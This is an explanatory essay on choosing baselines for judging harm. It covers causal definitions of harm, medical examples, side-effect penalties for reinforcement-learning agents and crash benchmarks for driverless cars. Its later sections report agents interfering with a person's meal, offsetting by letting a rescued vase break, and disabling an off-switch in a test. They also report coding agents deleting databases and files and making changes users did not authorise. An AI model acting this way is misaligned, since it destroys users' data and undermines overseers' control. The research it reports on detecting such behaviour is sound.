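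The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The remedy is also hard to apply, because it requires knowledge that experiments cannot fully supply. The figure of 10 deaths in the table assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to survive untreated. The number of people Treatment 2 kills who would otherwise have lived could range from 0, if all the allergic patients would have died untreated, to 20, if all of them would have survived. A trial would find the same survival rates in each case, since nobody can both take a treatment and go without it. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, stress that even a randomised trial can only give a range for the share of people a treatment makes worse off.

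Yan and colleagues also separate the harm a drug does directly from the harm it does through a side effect. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the patients and the side effect harms the other half, but in each patient the other effect makes up for the loss, so nobody is worse off overall. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss a chance to improve the drug by removing the side effect in the patients it hurts.

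Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to data from earlier trials. With a default of no drug, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day when harm carried no penalty and 17.3 mg when the harm aversion was 100. Close to the best dose, small gains in effectiveness came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's benefit by only 2%.

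These figures suggest that accepting a slightly smaller average benefit can sometimes prevent most of the harm. But "harm" here covers only worse psychiatric symptoms, not side effects such as weight gain. The result also depends on an assumption about how each patient's outcome on the drug relates to the outcome the same patient would have had without it. No trial can observe that relationship.

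### The patient with a rare allergy

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions using the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug and sets off a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the guidelines recommend the drug, we compare the prescription with itself and find no harm.

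Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be what the doctor ought to do. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare giving it with giving no drug. If a doctor neglects to give a recommended drug and the patient dies, we should compare that omission with giving the drug. These choices are sensible, but they set different baselines for a doctor who gives the drug and one who withholds it, and Richens and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing between the baselines.

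They also offer counterexamples to default utilities. In one, a woman keeps a golf club that she could have given to a friend. A robber then attacks the friend, but would not have dared to if the friend had been holding a club. The robber surely harms the friend, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But the woman's choice also led to the robbery, and giving away the club would have prevented it. The definition therefore implies that she harmed her friend too.

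A default utility is, in effect, a standard for how well off the victim should be, whoever is responsible for meeting it. If the default for a starving man is having enough to eat, everyone who could have fed him but didn't harms him, whether or not they owed him food. This counts more people as harming him than the collapse argument about global poverty would, since that argument required a duty to help. Default actions avoid the problem because each person can have their own: the robber's can be not robbing, and the woman's can be keeping the club. Beckers and colleagues could let the default utility vary with the agent too, but they would then have to decide what each agent was supposed to do.

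In another counterexample, a thief takes money from a man's account, and a colleague who pities the man replaces it. The man ends up at his default utility, so by the default-utility definition the theft did not harm him. Default actions can handle this case, but only if we also hold the colleague's gift fixed when we imagine the thief leaving the money alone.

In a third case, an officer sees one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under the definition. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their 2024 paper but set it aside as a difficulty for theories of causation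 in general.

### Measuring the amount

The definition with a default utility can also give an amount of harm. Beckers and colleagues find the best outcome that some alternative would have led to, cap it at the default, and subtract the actual outcome:

*amount of harm = (best alternative outcome or default, whichever is lower) − actual outcome*

Suppose the bill in an American restaurant is $100 and the usual tip is $20. A customer with only $5 in cash, and no other way to tip, leaves $1. The harm is $4, because the waiter could not have got more than $5 from her. If she had $30, the harm would be $19. A tip of $20 or more does no harm, however much she has.

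Beckers and colleagues also allow a gap between the levels at which harm ends and benefit begins. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper one is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one in that range is neither.

For the two treatments, they set the default at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. The same method gives the figure for no treatment in the right-hand column.

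| Harmed, out of 100 patients | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: being cured |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 20 |

Leaving everyone untreated does no harm by one measure and by far the most harm by the other. Beckers and colleagues think the first result is unacceptable, since a hospital could avoid all harm by treating nobody. Richens and colleagues can correctly answer that their system also counts the lives it saves, but whether it treats patients still depends on its harm aversion. If Treatment 2 were the only one available, a system with a harm aversion above 3 would leave patients untreated, and 30 more in every hundred would die. The aripiprazole study used harm aversions of 10 and 100 in the two settings that penalised harm.

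The right-hand measure has a different weakness. It counts 16 patients as harmed by Treatment 1, although none of them ended up worse off than they would have been without treatment. They died because they did not get Treatment 2, which would have saved them, although as far as anyone could tell beforehand, it might equally have killed them. Most people would say the doctor failed to save these patients rather than harmed them.

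The default can also decide which treatment does less harm. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a drug keeps a patient stable at 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, at 1, or kills the patient. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the drug's expected harm is 0.45, because surgery would have done better nine times out of ten, and the expected harm of surgery is 0.05. If the patient has got used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug's expected harm falls to zero and that of surgery stays at 0.05. Someone who wanted only to minimise harm would switch from surgery to the drug, although neither treatment had changed.

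### Three treatments in a circle

Another problem arises when the baseline changes over time. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider definitions that count how many people a new treatment leaves worse off than they would be under the current standard of care. Their example compares three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

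| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop severe drug resistance, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, severe resistance, milder resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and full recovery. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of its patients would have done better with no treatment.

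Sawant and Stensrud propose calling a treatment harmful if it lowers *average* well-being compared with the standard of care. Rankings by average well-being cannot be circular, and trials can measure the averages. But this definition loses the distinction that Richens and colleagues wanted between Treatments 1 and 2, because the two have the same survival rate. The rankings also depend heavily on the numerical value assigned to each outcome. Sawant and Stensrud show that different values can put the three tuberculosis options in any order, even if everyone agrees that death is the worst outcome and full recovery the best.

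The circle is a good reason not to count small and large losses equally while changing the baseline at every step. It is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues, whose score depends on the size of each loss. If the default action stays fixed, each treatment gets a single score, so the ranking is always consistent.

### Who sets the default

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as a strength. Richens and colleagues likewise leave the default action to whoever uses their definition. Newer work mostly does the same. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of an AI agent's decision against a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it against another action that does worse on average.

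In the example of the worker's bonus, if the employer could have paid the usual bonus, we can set the default utility at the level in any row of the original table of baselines, and the formula gives the amount of harm in that row. We therefore need some other way to choose the baseline.

The causal part of the definition is more useful, because it explains the heart attack and Slow Decline whichever sensible default we choose, and it separates disputes about the facts from disputes about the standard. The manufacturer and the driver can see that they disagree about a fact, what an alert would have achieved, while an American and a European arguing about the waiter can see that they disagree about the standard, what waiters may expect.

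Freedom to choose the default is more worrying when people choose it after they have decided on the verdict. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues let the modeller choose which causal paths to count, which leaves room to tailor the results. Richens and colleagues object that a default utility is sometimes hard to justify except by the answer it gives. Both objections are fair, and they also apply to default actions.

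A default that sounds neutral can still depend on an unstated choice of baseline. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing him does harm while sparing him harms nobody. But the five patients are currently alive, so dying would put them below that default. Since using his organs would have prevented their deaths, the definition implies that sparing him harms all five. It avoids this result only if the default for the patients is the death they face if the hospital does nothing, which is an inaction baseline.

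A regulator could prevent some of this tailoring by publishing the defaults in advance. It might rule that the default for people in self-driving cars is to arrive unhurt, and list the manoeuvres that count as available. Manufacturers would then know before a crash how the regulator would judge it. But the regulator would still need a reason to choose that default over another, such as the injuries that people usually suffer on the same roads. Neither definition provides such a reason.

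## Baselines in penalties for AI side effects

Formal definitions of harm require someone to decide in advance how well off each person should be, or which act is the default. From about 2018, AI researchers tried the less demanding approach of penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, without listing the people it might harm or the things it might break.

Side effects are a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Suppose a designer rewards a household robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so the robot has no reason to go around it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but then also has to anticipate other harms, such as damaging the lamp or the carpet or hurting the cat.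 Computer scientists met a similar difficulty in the 1960s, called the frame problem, which is that a full description of an action has to include everything the action leaves unchanged.

### A penalty for leaving the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out a general form for such a penalty:

*total reward = task reward − weight × deviation of the current state from a baseline state*

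This resembles the comparative schema for harm, but compares states of the world instead of levels of well-being. The weight allows a valuable task to justify some damage. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward for walking around the vase and 5 for breaking either the vase or some eggs. It will walk around the vase, but if an omelette earns 50, it will still break the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from making the omelette.

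Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- **Starting state:** how things were when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing at the last step, but had acted as it did until then.

They also had to define "deviation". One simple measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than from the baseline, and averages these losses over all states. If half the possible states of a room contain an intact vase, breaking the vase puts that half out of reach and gives a deviation of 0.5.

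### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in grid worlds, which are simple simulated floors divided into squares. In one, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as fast without pushing the sushi off the belt, and it should leave the sushi alone.

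In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it there for the rest of the 20 steps.

The scores below are for the version of relative reachability in which a state that takes longer to reach counts as partly lost. They run from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

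| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0: the agent pushes the sushi off the belt | High |
| Inaction from the start | Near 1 | 0: the agent puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | High |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent loses reward when the person eats, because it can no longer reach any state that has sushi in it. It can avoid this loss by taking the person's meal away, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. The baseline has the same fault in Slow Decline, where comparing before and after leads us to blame the doctor for the disease. That mistake only produces a false verdict, but an agent trained with this baseline learns to stop people eating, so it would have been better to have no penalty.

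With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the person eating the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But it does have a reason to let the vase break after collecting the reward for rescuing it. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5, and the agent loses 1 for each later step on which it is still intact. An agent that leaves the vase in safety finishes with 50 − 15 = 35, while one that collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt keeps nearly all of the 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The agent stopped doing it when they penalised only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so carried no penalty.

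Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting because it compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. The agent loses a little reward once, when it rescues the vase. If it then puts the vase back on the belt, that act is compared with leaving the vase in safety, so the agent loses reward for the breakage. This works only if the comparison includes later effects, because a vase that has just gone back on the belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow in both situations if the agent did nothing further, and compare the results.

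Measuring side effects against inaction from the start assesses the agent's whole course of conduct, while measuring them against stepwise inaction assesses each act separately. Whether Batman harms Robin by giving him golf clubs and then taking them back likewise depends on whether we assess the two acts together or separately.

### The winding road

Stepwise inaction passed both tests, but Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which it fails. An agent is driving a car along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside. So the agent loses no reward if it spills the coffee by driving badly, because the coffee would also have spilled if it had done nothing.

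This is the preemption problem again. Spilt coffee looks harmless compared with a crash, just as Knight's choking of Phil looks harmless compared with the dismemberment that would have replaced it. A baseline of inaction from the start would handle this case if the car had begun the day in a garage. But the underlying difficulty, which Bob's dog also raises for the worse-than-nothing account, is that doing nothing is not neutral for an agent that has already taken charge of something.

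Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but think such a default would be hard to define without reference to the task. This is in effect a normal-course baseline. A designer who adopts it has to define what is normal for each task, such as driving, cooking or filing.

### How far the philosophical match goes

| Baseline in the penalty | Closest philosophical baseline | Failure in an AI example | Similar failure in a human example |
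|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Status quo, just before the act | Stops a person eating | Blames the doctor in Slow Decline |
| Inaction from the start | Inaction, over the agent's whole conduct | Rescues the vase, then lets it break | Finds no harm when Batman gives and takes back the clubs |
| Stepwise inaction | Inaction, judged act by act | Ignores the spilt coffee | Finds no harm when Bob stops feeding his dog |
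| Following the road | Normal course | Needs a standard for each task | Gives four verdicts on Rosa's dog |

None of these is strictly a counterfactual baseline, because none depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. The designer stipulates that the alternative is inaction, much as formal definitions of harm stipulate a default action. These penalties also match Immerman's account only loosely, because it compares an act with doing nothing *to a particular person*, while they compare it with doing nothing at all.

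A more serious mismatch is that the penalties measure changes in states or options, not in anyone's well-being. Relative reachability considers only which states *the agent* can reach. In the sushi world, the hungry person matters only as something that makes sushi disappear. With stepwise inaction, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but it would have the same reason to do so if the person were allergic to fish. The penalties also treat a cherished vase and an ugly one the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty would then be closer to a measure of harm, but the designer would again need to find out what is good for the people concerned.

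The penalties also don't account for what anyone is owed. The penalty is the same whether the person at the end of the belt has paid for the sushi or is stealing it from another customer. A robot that a family bought to watch their toddler has a deviation of zero if it stands still while the child falls into a pond.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a different measure of deviation. They were worried that a designer might specify the wrong reward, and that the agent might do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent should remain able to pursue other goals, which may include the one the designer should have specified. It works like this:

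1. Give the agent some extra goals besides its task. They can be random.
2. For each available action, estimate how well the agent could still achieve each extra goal afterwards.
3. Estimate the same thing for doing nothing at that step.
4. Add up the differences, counting gains as well as losses, and divide by the agent's total ability to achieve the extra goals if it does nothing.
5. Multiply the result by a weight and subtract it from the task reward.

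Suppose the two extra goals are polishing a vase and reaching a door. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10 on the vase goal and 8 on the door goal, for a total of 18. If it walks through the vase, it could score 0 and 9. The differences add up to 11, which is about 0.61 of 18. With Turner and colleagues' standard weight of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.41, a large share of a task reward of 1.

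Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their grid worlds. Their explanation is that goals overlap, so breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. With stepwise inaction as the baseline and a planner that could look ahead, the method passed all five of their tests. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and with inaction from the start as the baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

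The method penalizes gains as well as losses because of another test, in which the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. Penalizing gains is a sensible precaution, but it makes the penalty correspond less closely to harm. On a comparative account, only a shortfall from the baseline is a harm, whereas this method can also penalize an agent for making an improvement.

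### Tasks that may come later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a simpler reason to care about side effects: we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore gave the agent extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks.

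On its own, this brought interference back. Someone might later want a task done with the sushi, so the agent took it off the belt. Their solution was to filter the future tasks through a baseline. In worlds without chance events, the rule is:

*credit for a future task = how easily the agent could complete it now, or how easily it could have done so after doing nothing, whichever is lower*

The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, because an agent that had done nothing would have no sushi. With the filter, interference fell from once per episode to zero, and the agent also avoided side effects in the vase world and in a world where a box could get stuck in a corner. A neural-network approximation, which could handle larger worlds, was less reliable. In the hardest world it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

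The baseline in this method represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the default turns out badly, the agent didn't cause the bad outcome, so it isn't a side effect. Defenders of the inaction baseline make a similar argument about neglect.

The 2020 paper also moved away from stepwise inaction, because of an example about a door. An agent must open the door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent loses reward for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the agent has no reason to close it. This resembles judging the kidnapper's job offer only from the point when the worker is already on the beach. Inaction from the start gives the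 agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had never moved.

But closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent is undoing an effect of its own earlier act. Krakovna and colleagues say it is desirable because the open door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase from the belt *was* the task. They suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, not just for rescuing it, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. This is a good solution when the designer can describe the task well, but it relies on the reward to separate good offsetting from bad, because the baseline can't do so by itself.

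Chance also complicates the baseline. Suppose that on 10% of days a person comes in and knocks over the vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those days, and shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. So its actions should be compared with what would have happened *on that day*, not with an average over all days. A simulator allows this comparison by replaying the same chance events with the agent doing nothing. Nobody can replay a real day, just as no drug trial can observe the same patient with and without the drug.

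### The starting state as evidence

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline involves an assumption about who has arranged the world. The starting state is a good baseline if people had things as they wanted them when the agent arrived. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) took up this idea, but used the starting state as evidence of what people want instead of penalising every departure from it.

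In the paper's main example, a robot enters a room where a woman called Alice has been moving about and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot works out how likely each preference she might have would be to produce the room it sees, picks the ones that make the room most likely, and adds them to the task it has been given.

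Shah and colleagues tested this on several small problems:

- A toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for any departure from the starting state broke the train at once, to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice didn't mind where the train was, and left it running.
- There are apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. The robot had no task at all, but inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.
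- The train needs batteries, and one of the two spare batteries has gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and used the other battery when the train needed it. Robots with ordinary side-effect penalties left the battery alone and let the train stop, unless their task reward included the train.
- A vase stands far from any route that Alice would have taken. Its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it.

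Using the starting state as evidence is clearly better than using it as a fixed standard, because it lets the robot make changes that people would welcome. Krakovna and colleagues predicted, in a later revision of their 2018 paper, that the method would cause interference where things change by themselves. The toy train example shows that it needn't, at least when Alice plainly didn't mind the change.

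The weakness of this method is that the state of a place mostly reveals the preferences of whoever had the power to arrange it. Shah and colleagues assume there is only one person whose preferences matter. A robot arriving on a Jamaican plantation in 1832 could learn a great deal from the cane fields about what the planter wanted, but very little about what the enslaved people wanted. Like some defences of the status quo, the method relies on people having had a fair say in shaping the present state.

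*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robots with more complicated movements by training a model to work backwards from the observed state. The extended method performed fairly well with only a few observed states, but according to the paper, such information can't completely replace a reward.

### Later penalties

Some recent work still uses the older baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction to avoid both interference and repeated penalties for the same act, and it penalises only changes for the worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise a language-model agent when several overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default.

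*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything around them. It ranks low impact below obedience and truthfulness but above the agent's task. It defines "doing nothing" as an imaginary act that leaves the world unchanged, so the inaction and status quo baselines coincide. That is harmless as long as only the agent changes the world. In the sushi restaurant, however, the person's meal would count as a change, and the agent could again have an incentive to interfere.

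Li and Shi (2026) use no baseline state in *RLVP*. They train language-model agents with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for bad actions that a program can detect, such as deleting a database. On a set of real command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The small model they trained rarely finished these tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the penalty reduces performance. In their simpler tests, agents had high success with few violations.

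When Li and Shi used the penalty without any reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run because the safest policy was to do nothing. They call this the *inaction trap* and advise designers to penalise bad acts but never a lack of progress. The 2018 formula has the same weakness if the penalty's weight is too high, because an agent can avoid the penalty from an inaction baseline by doing nothing.

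### Testing what agents do without permission

Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and run commands on people's computers, so their side effects also occur outside grid worlds. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the company PocketOS's production database and a backup in 2026. OpenAI lists avoiding "data-destructive actions" among the safety measures specific to its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

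One way to test for such behaviour is to compare the files before and after a task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether coding agents have created, changed or deleted files without being asked. In file-management tasks, two agents, each running on three different models, made unrequested deletions in 8% to 24% of cases. This is a starting-state baseline with an exception for requested changes. It works because the agent is almost the only thing changing the files during the test. In an office where colleagues were editing the same files, this baseline would count their changes as the agent's.

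Other tests judge agents by what the user has permitted. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted that file. On a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. The product's design also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that searches for scenarios likely to provoke overstepping, reports a rate of 19.51%. Both studies chose scenarios likely to reveal overstepping, so their figures don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

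*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to office work, with 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Its measure is simple:

*collateral damage = the changes the agent made, minus the changes the user authorised*

Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% otherwise. Task completion was a poor indicator of whether a model stayed within its permissions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

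These tests set a standard for what the agent may do, which the early penalties lacked. This standard resembles an entitlement baseline, but only for the user. It also depends partly on what is normal, because users rarely list everything that is off-limits and the test's writer has to decide what an ordinary request allows.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* makes clear that an agent can break the standard without doing harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and two emails fit. An agent that picks one without asking has overstepped, even if it happens to pick the right one and nobody is worse off. An agent can also do harm while meeting the standard. If a landlord tells an agent to cancel the repair of a tenant's heating, the agent makes exactly the change the landlord authorised. The test would record no collateral damage, although the tenant is left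 without heating and may have been owed the repair.

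## Human performance as the baseline for harm by AI systems

When an AI system takes over a job that people used to do, such as driving or reading scans, it seems natural to judge it by how well a human would have done. But "a human" leaves the baseline open. We could compare the system with:

- the average person who does the job, including those who are tired, careless or drunk
- a careful and competent person
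- the particular person whom the system replaced
- the best available alternative, which may be another AI system or a person working with one.

Comparing an AI system with the average person uses a normal-course baseline, where "normal" means frequent. Comparing it with a careful person uses a standard that people ought to meet. The baseline is counterfactual if the comparison is with the particular person who would otherwise have done the task. Comparing the system with the best alternative is closer to Carlson's Maximizing Account.

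### The missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans and decide whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital can still argue that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

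Some invented figures show how both sides can be right. They cover 1,000 patients with operable tumours.

| | System finds the tumour | System misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor would find it | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Doctor would miss it | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The hospital finds 70 more tumours by using the system instead of a doctor. But the patient who died was one of the 80 whose tumours the system missed, and a doctor would have found 50 of those. The system therefore probably left this patient worse off, even though it benefits the hospital's patients as a group. Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute as a disagreement about the default utility.

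The hospital's argument is weaker if it had other options. If a doctor and the system both read every scan, and either could raise the alarm, they would find 970 of the tumours, so by comparison the hospital's policy misses 50 patients it could have helped. The hospital might answer that double reading is too expensive, or that the extra false alarms would lead to needless brain surgery. The dispute would then be about which options the hospital really had, like the dispute between the driver and the manufacturer whose car hit a safety fence.

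The family's argument also depends on whom the system replaced. In a small hospital with no specialist, perhaps nobody would have read the scan in time. The same system could then make the same mistake and leave the patient no worse off than before the hospital bought it.

### Crash rates and human benchmarks

Much of the evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

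| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The gap also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

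Waymo builds the benchmark for injuries like this:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
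3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Each step affects the result. Without the last one, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Location matters even more, since the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The benchmark also changes over time. The overall human figure was 3.91 in Waymo's previous release, which ran to March 2026.

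*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, makes the two sets of records comparable by removing minor bumps from the robotaxi side rather than adding unreported crashes to the human side. The researchers kept only the robotaxi crashes that people would probably have reported to the police. They estimated that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

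According to Quartz (2026), one limit analysts have pointed out is that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

A rate per mile also doesn't account for the total number of miles driven. Robotaxis can add miles, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drive empty between rides. At the rates in the table, though, injury crashes would increase only if Waymo's cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. So there is strong evidence that these cars are safer than average human drivers on the same streets, even allowing for some error in the benchmark.

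Waymo's comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence about careful drivers, because the benchmark includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo calls it a comparison with the "status quo" and says it would be hard to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

### The careful and competent driver

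Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety better "than it would otherwise be". The Act therefore uses both a standard for good driving and a counterfactual baseline for road safety.

Self-driving cars can make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful driver, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 2. Self-driving cars that have 3 would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would still crash more often than careful drivers. Cars that have 2 would be as safe as careful drivers, but could make the roads more dangerous if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken the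 train.

The principles were still a draft in June 2026, when the Department for Transport consulted the public on them in *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier suggested three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The department chose the careful and competent driver as the minimum. It argued that this standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are distracted or intoxicated.

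Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Others feared that a higher one would delay the benefits. On the figures above, if the government keeps cars with a rate of 3 off the road until they improve to 2, there will be 100 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that average people drive in their place. That is a good argument against waiting for perfect cars, but it applies equally to waiting for cars that drive as well as a careful driver.

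The department decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small to produce reliable crash statistics for some time. Instead it describes a good driver's behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft adds that any human data used for comparison should sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules, a condition Waymo's crash benchmark would not meet.

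### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. She reported minor injuries.

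Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that one of the company's cars braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo concluded that the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology.

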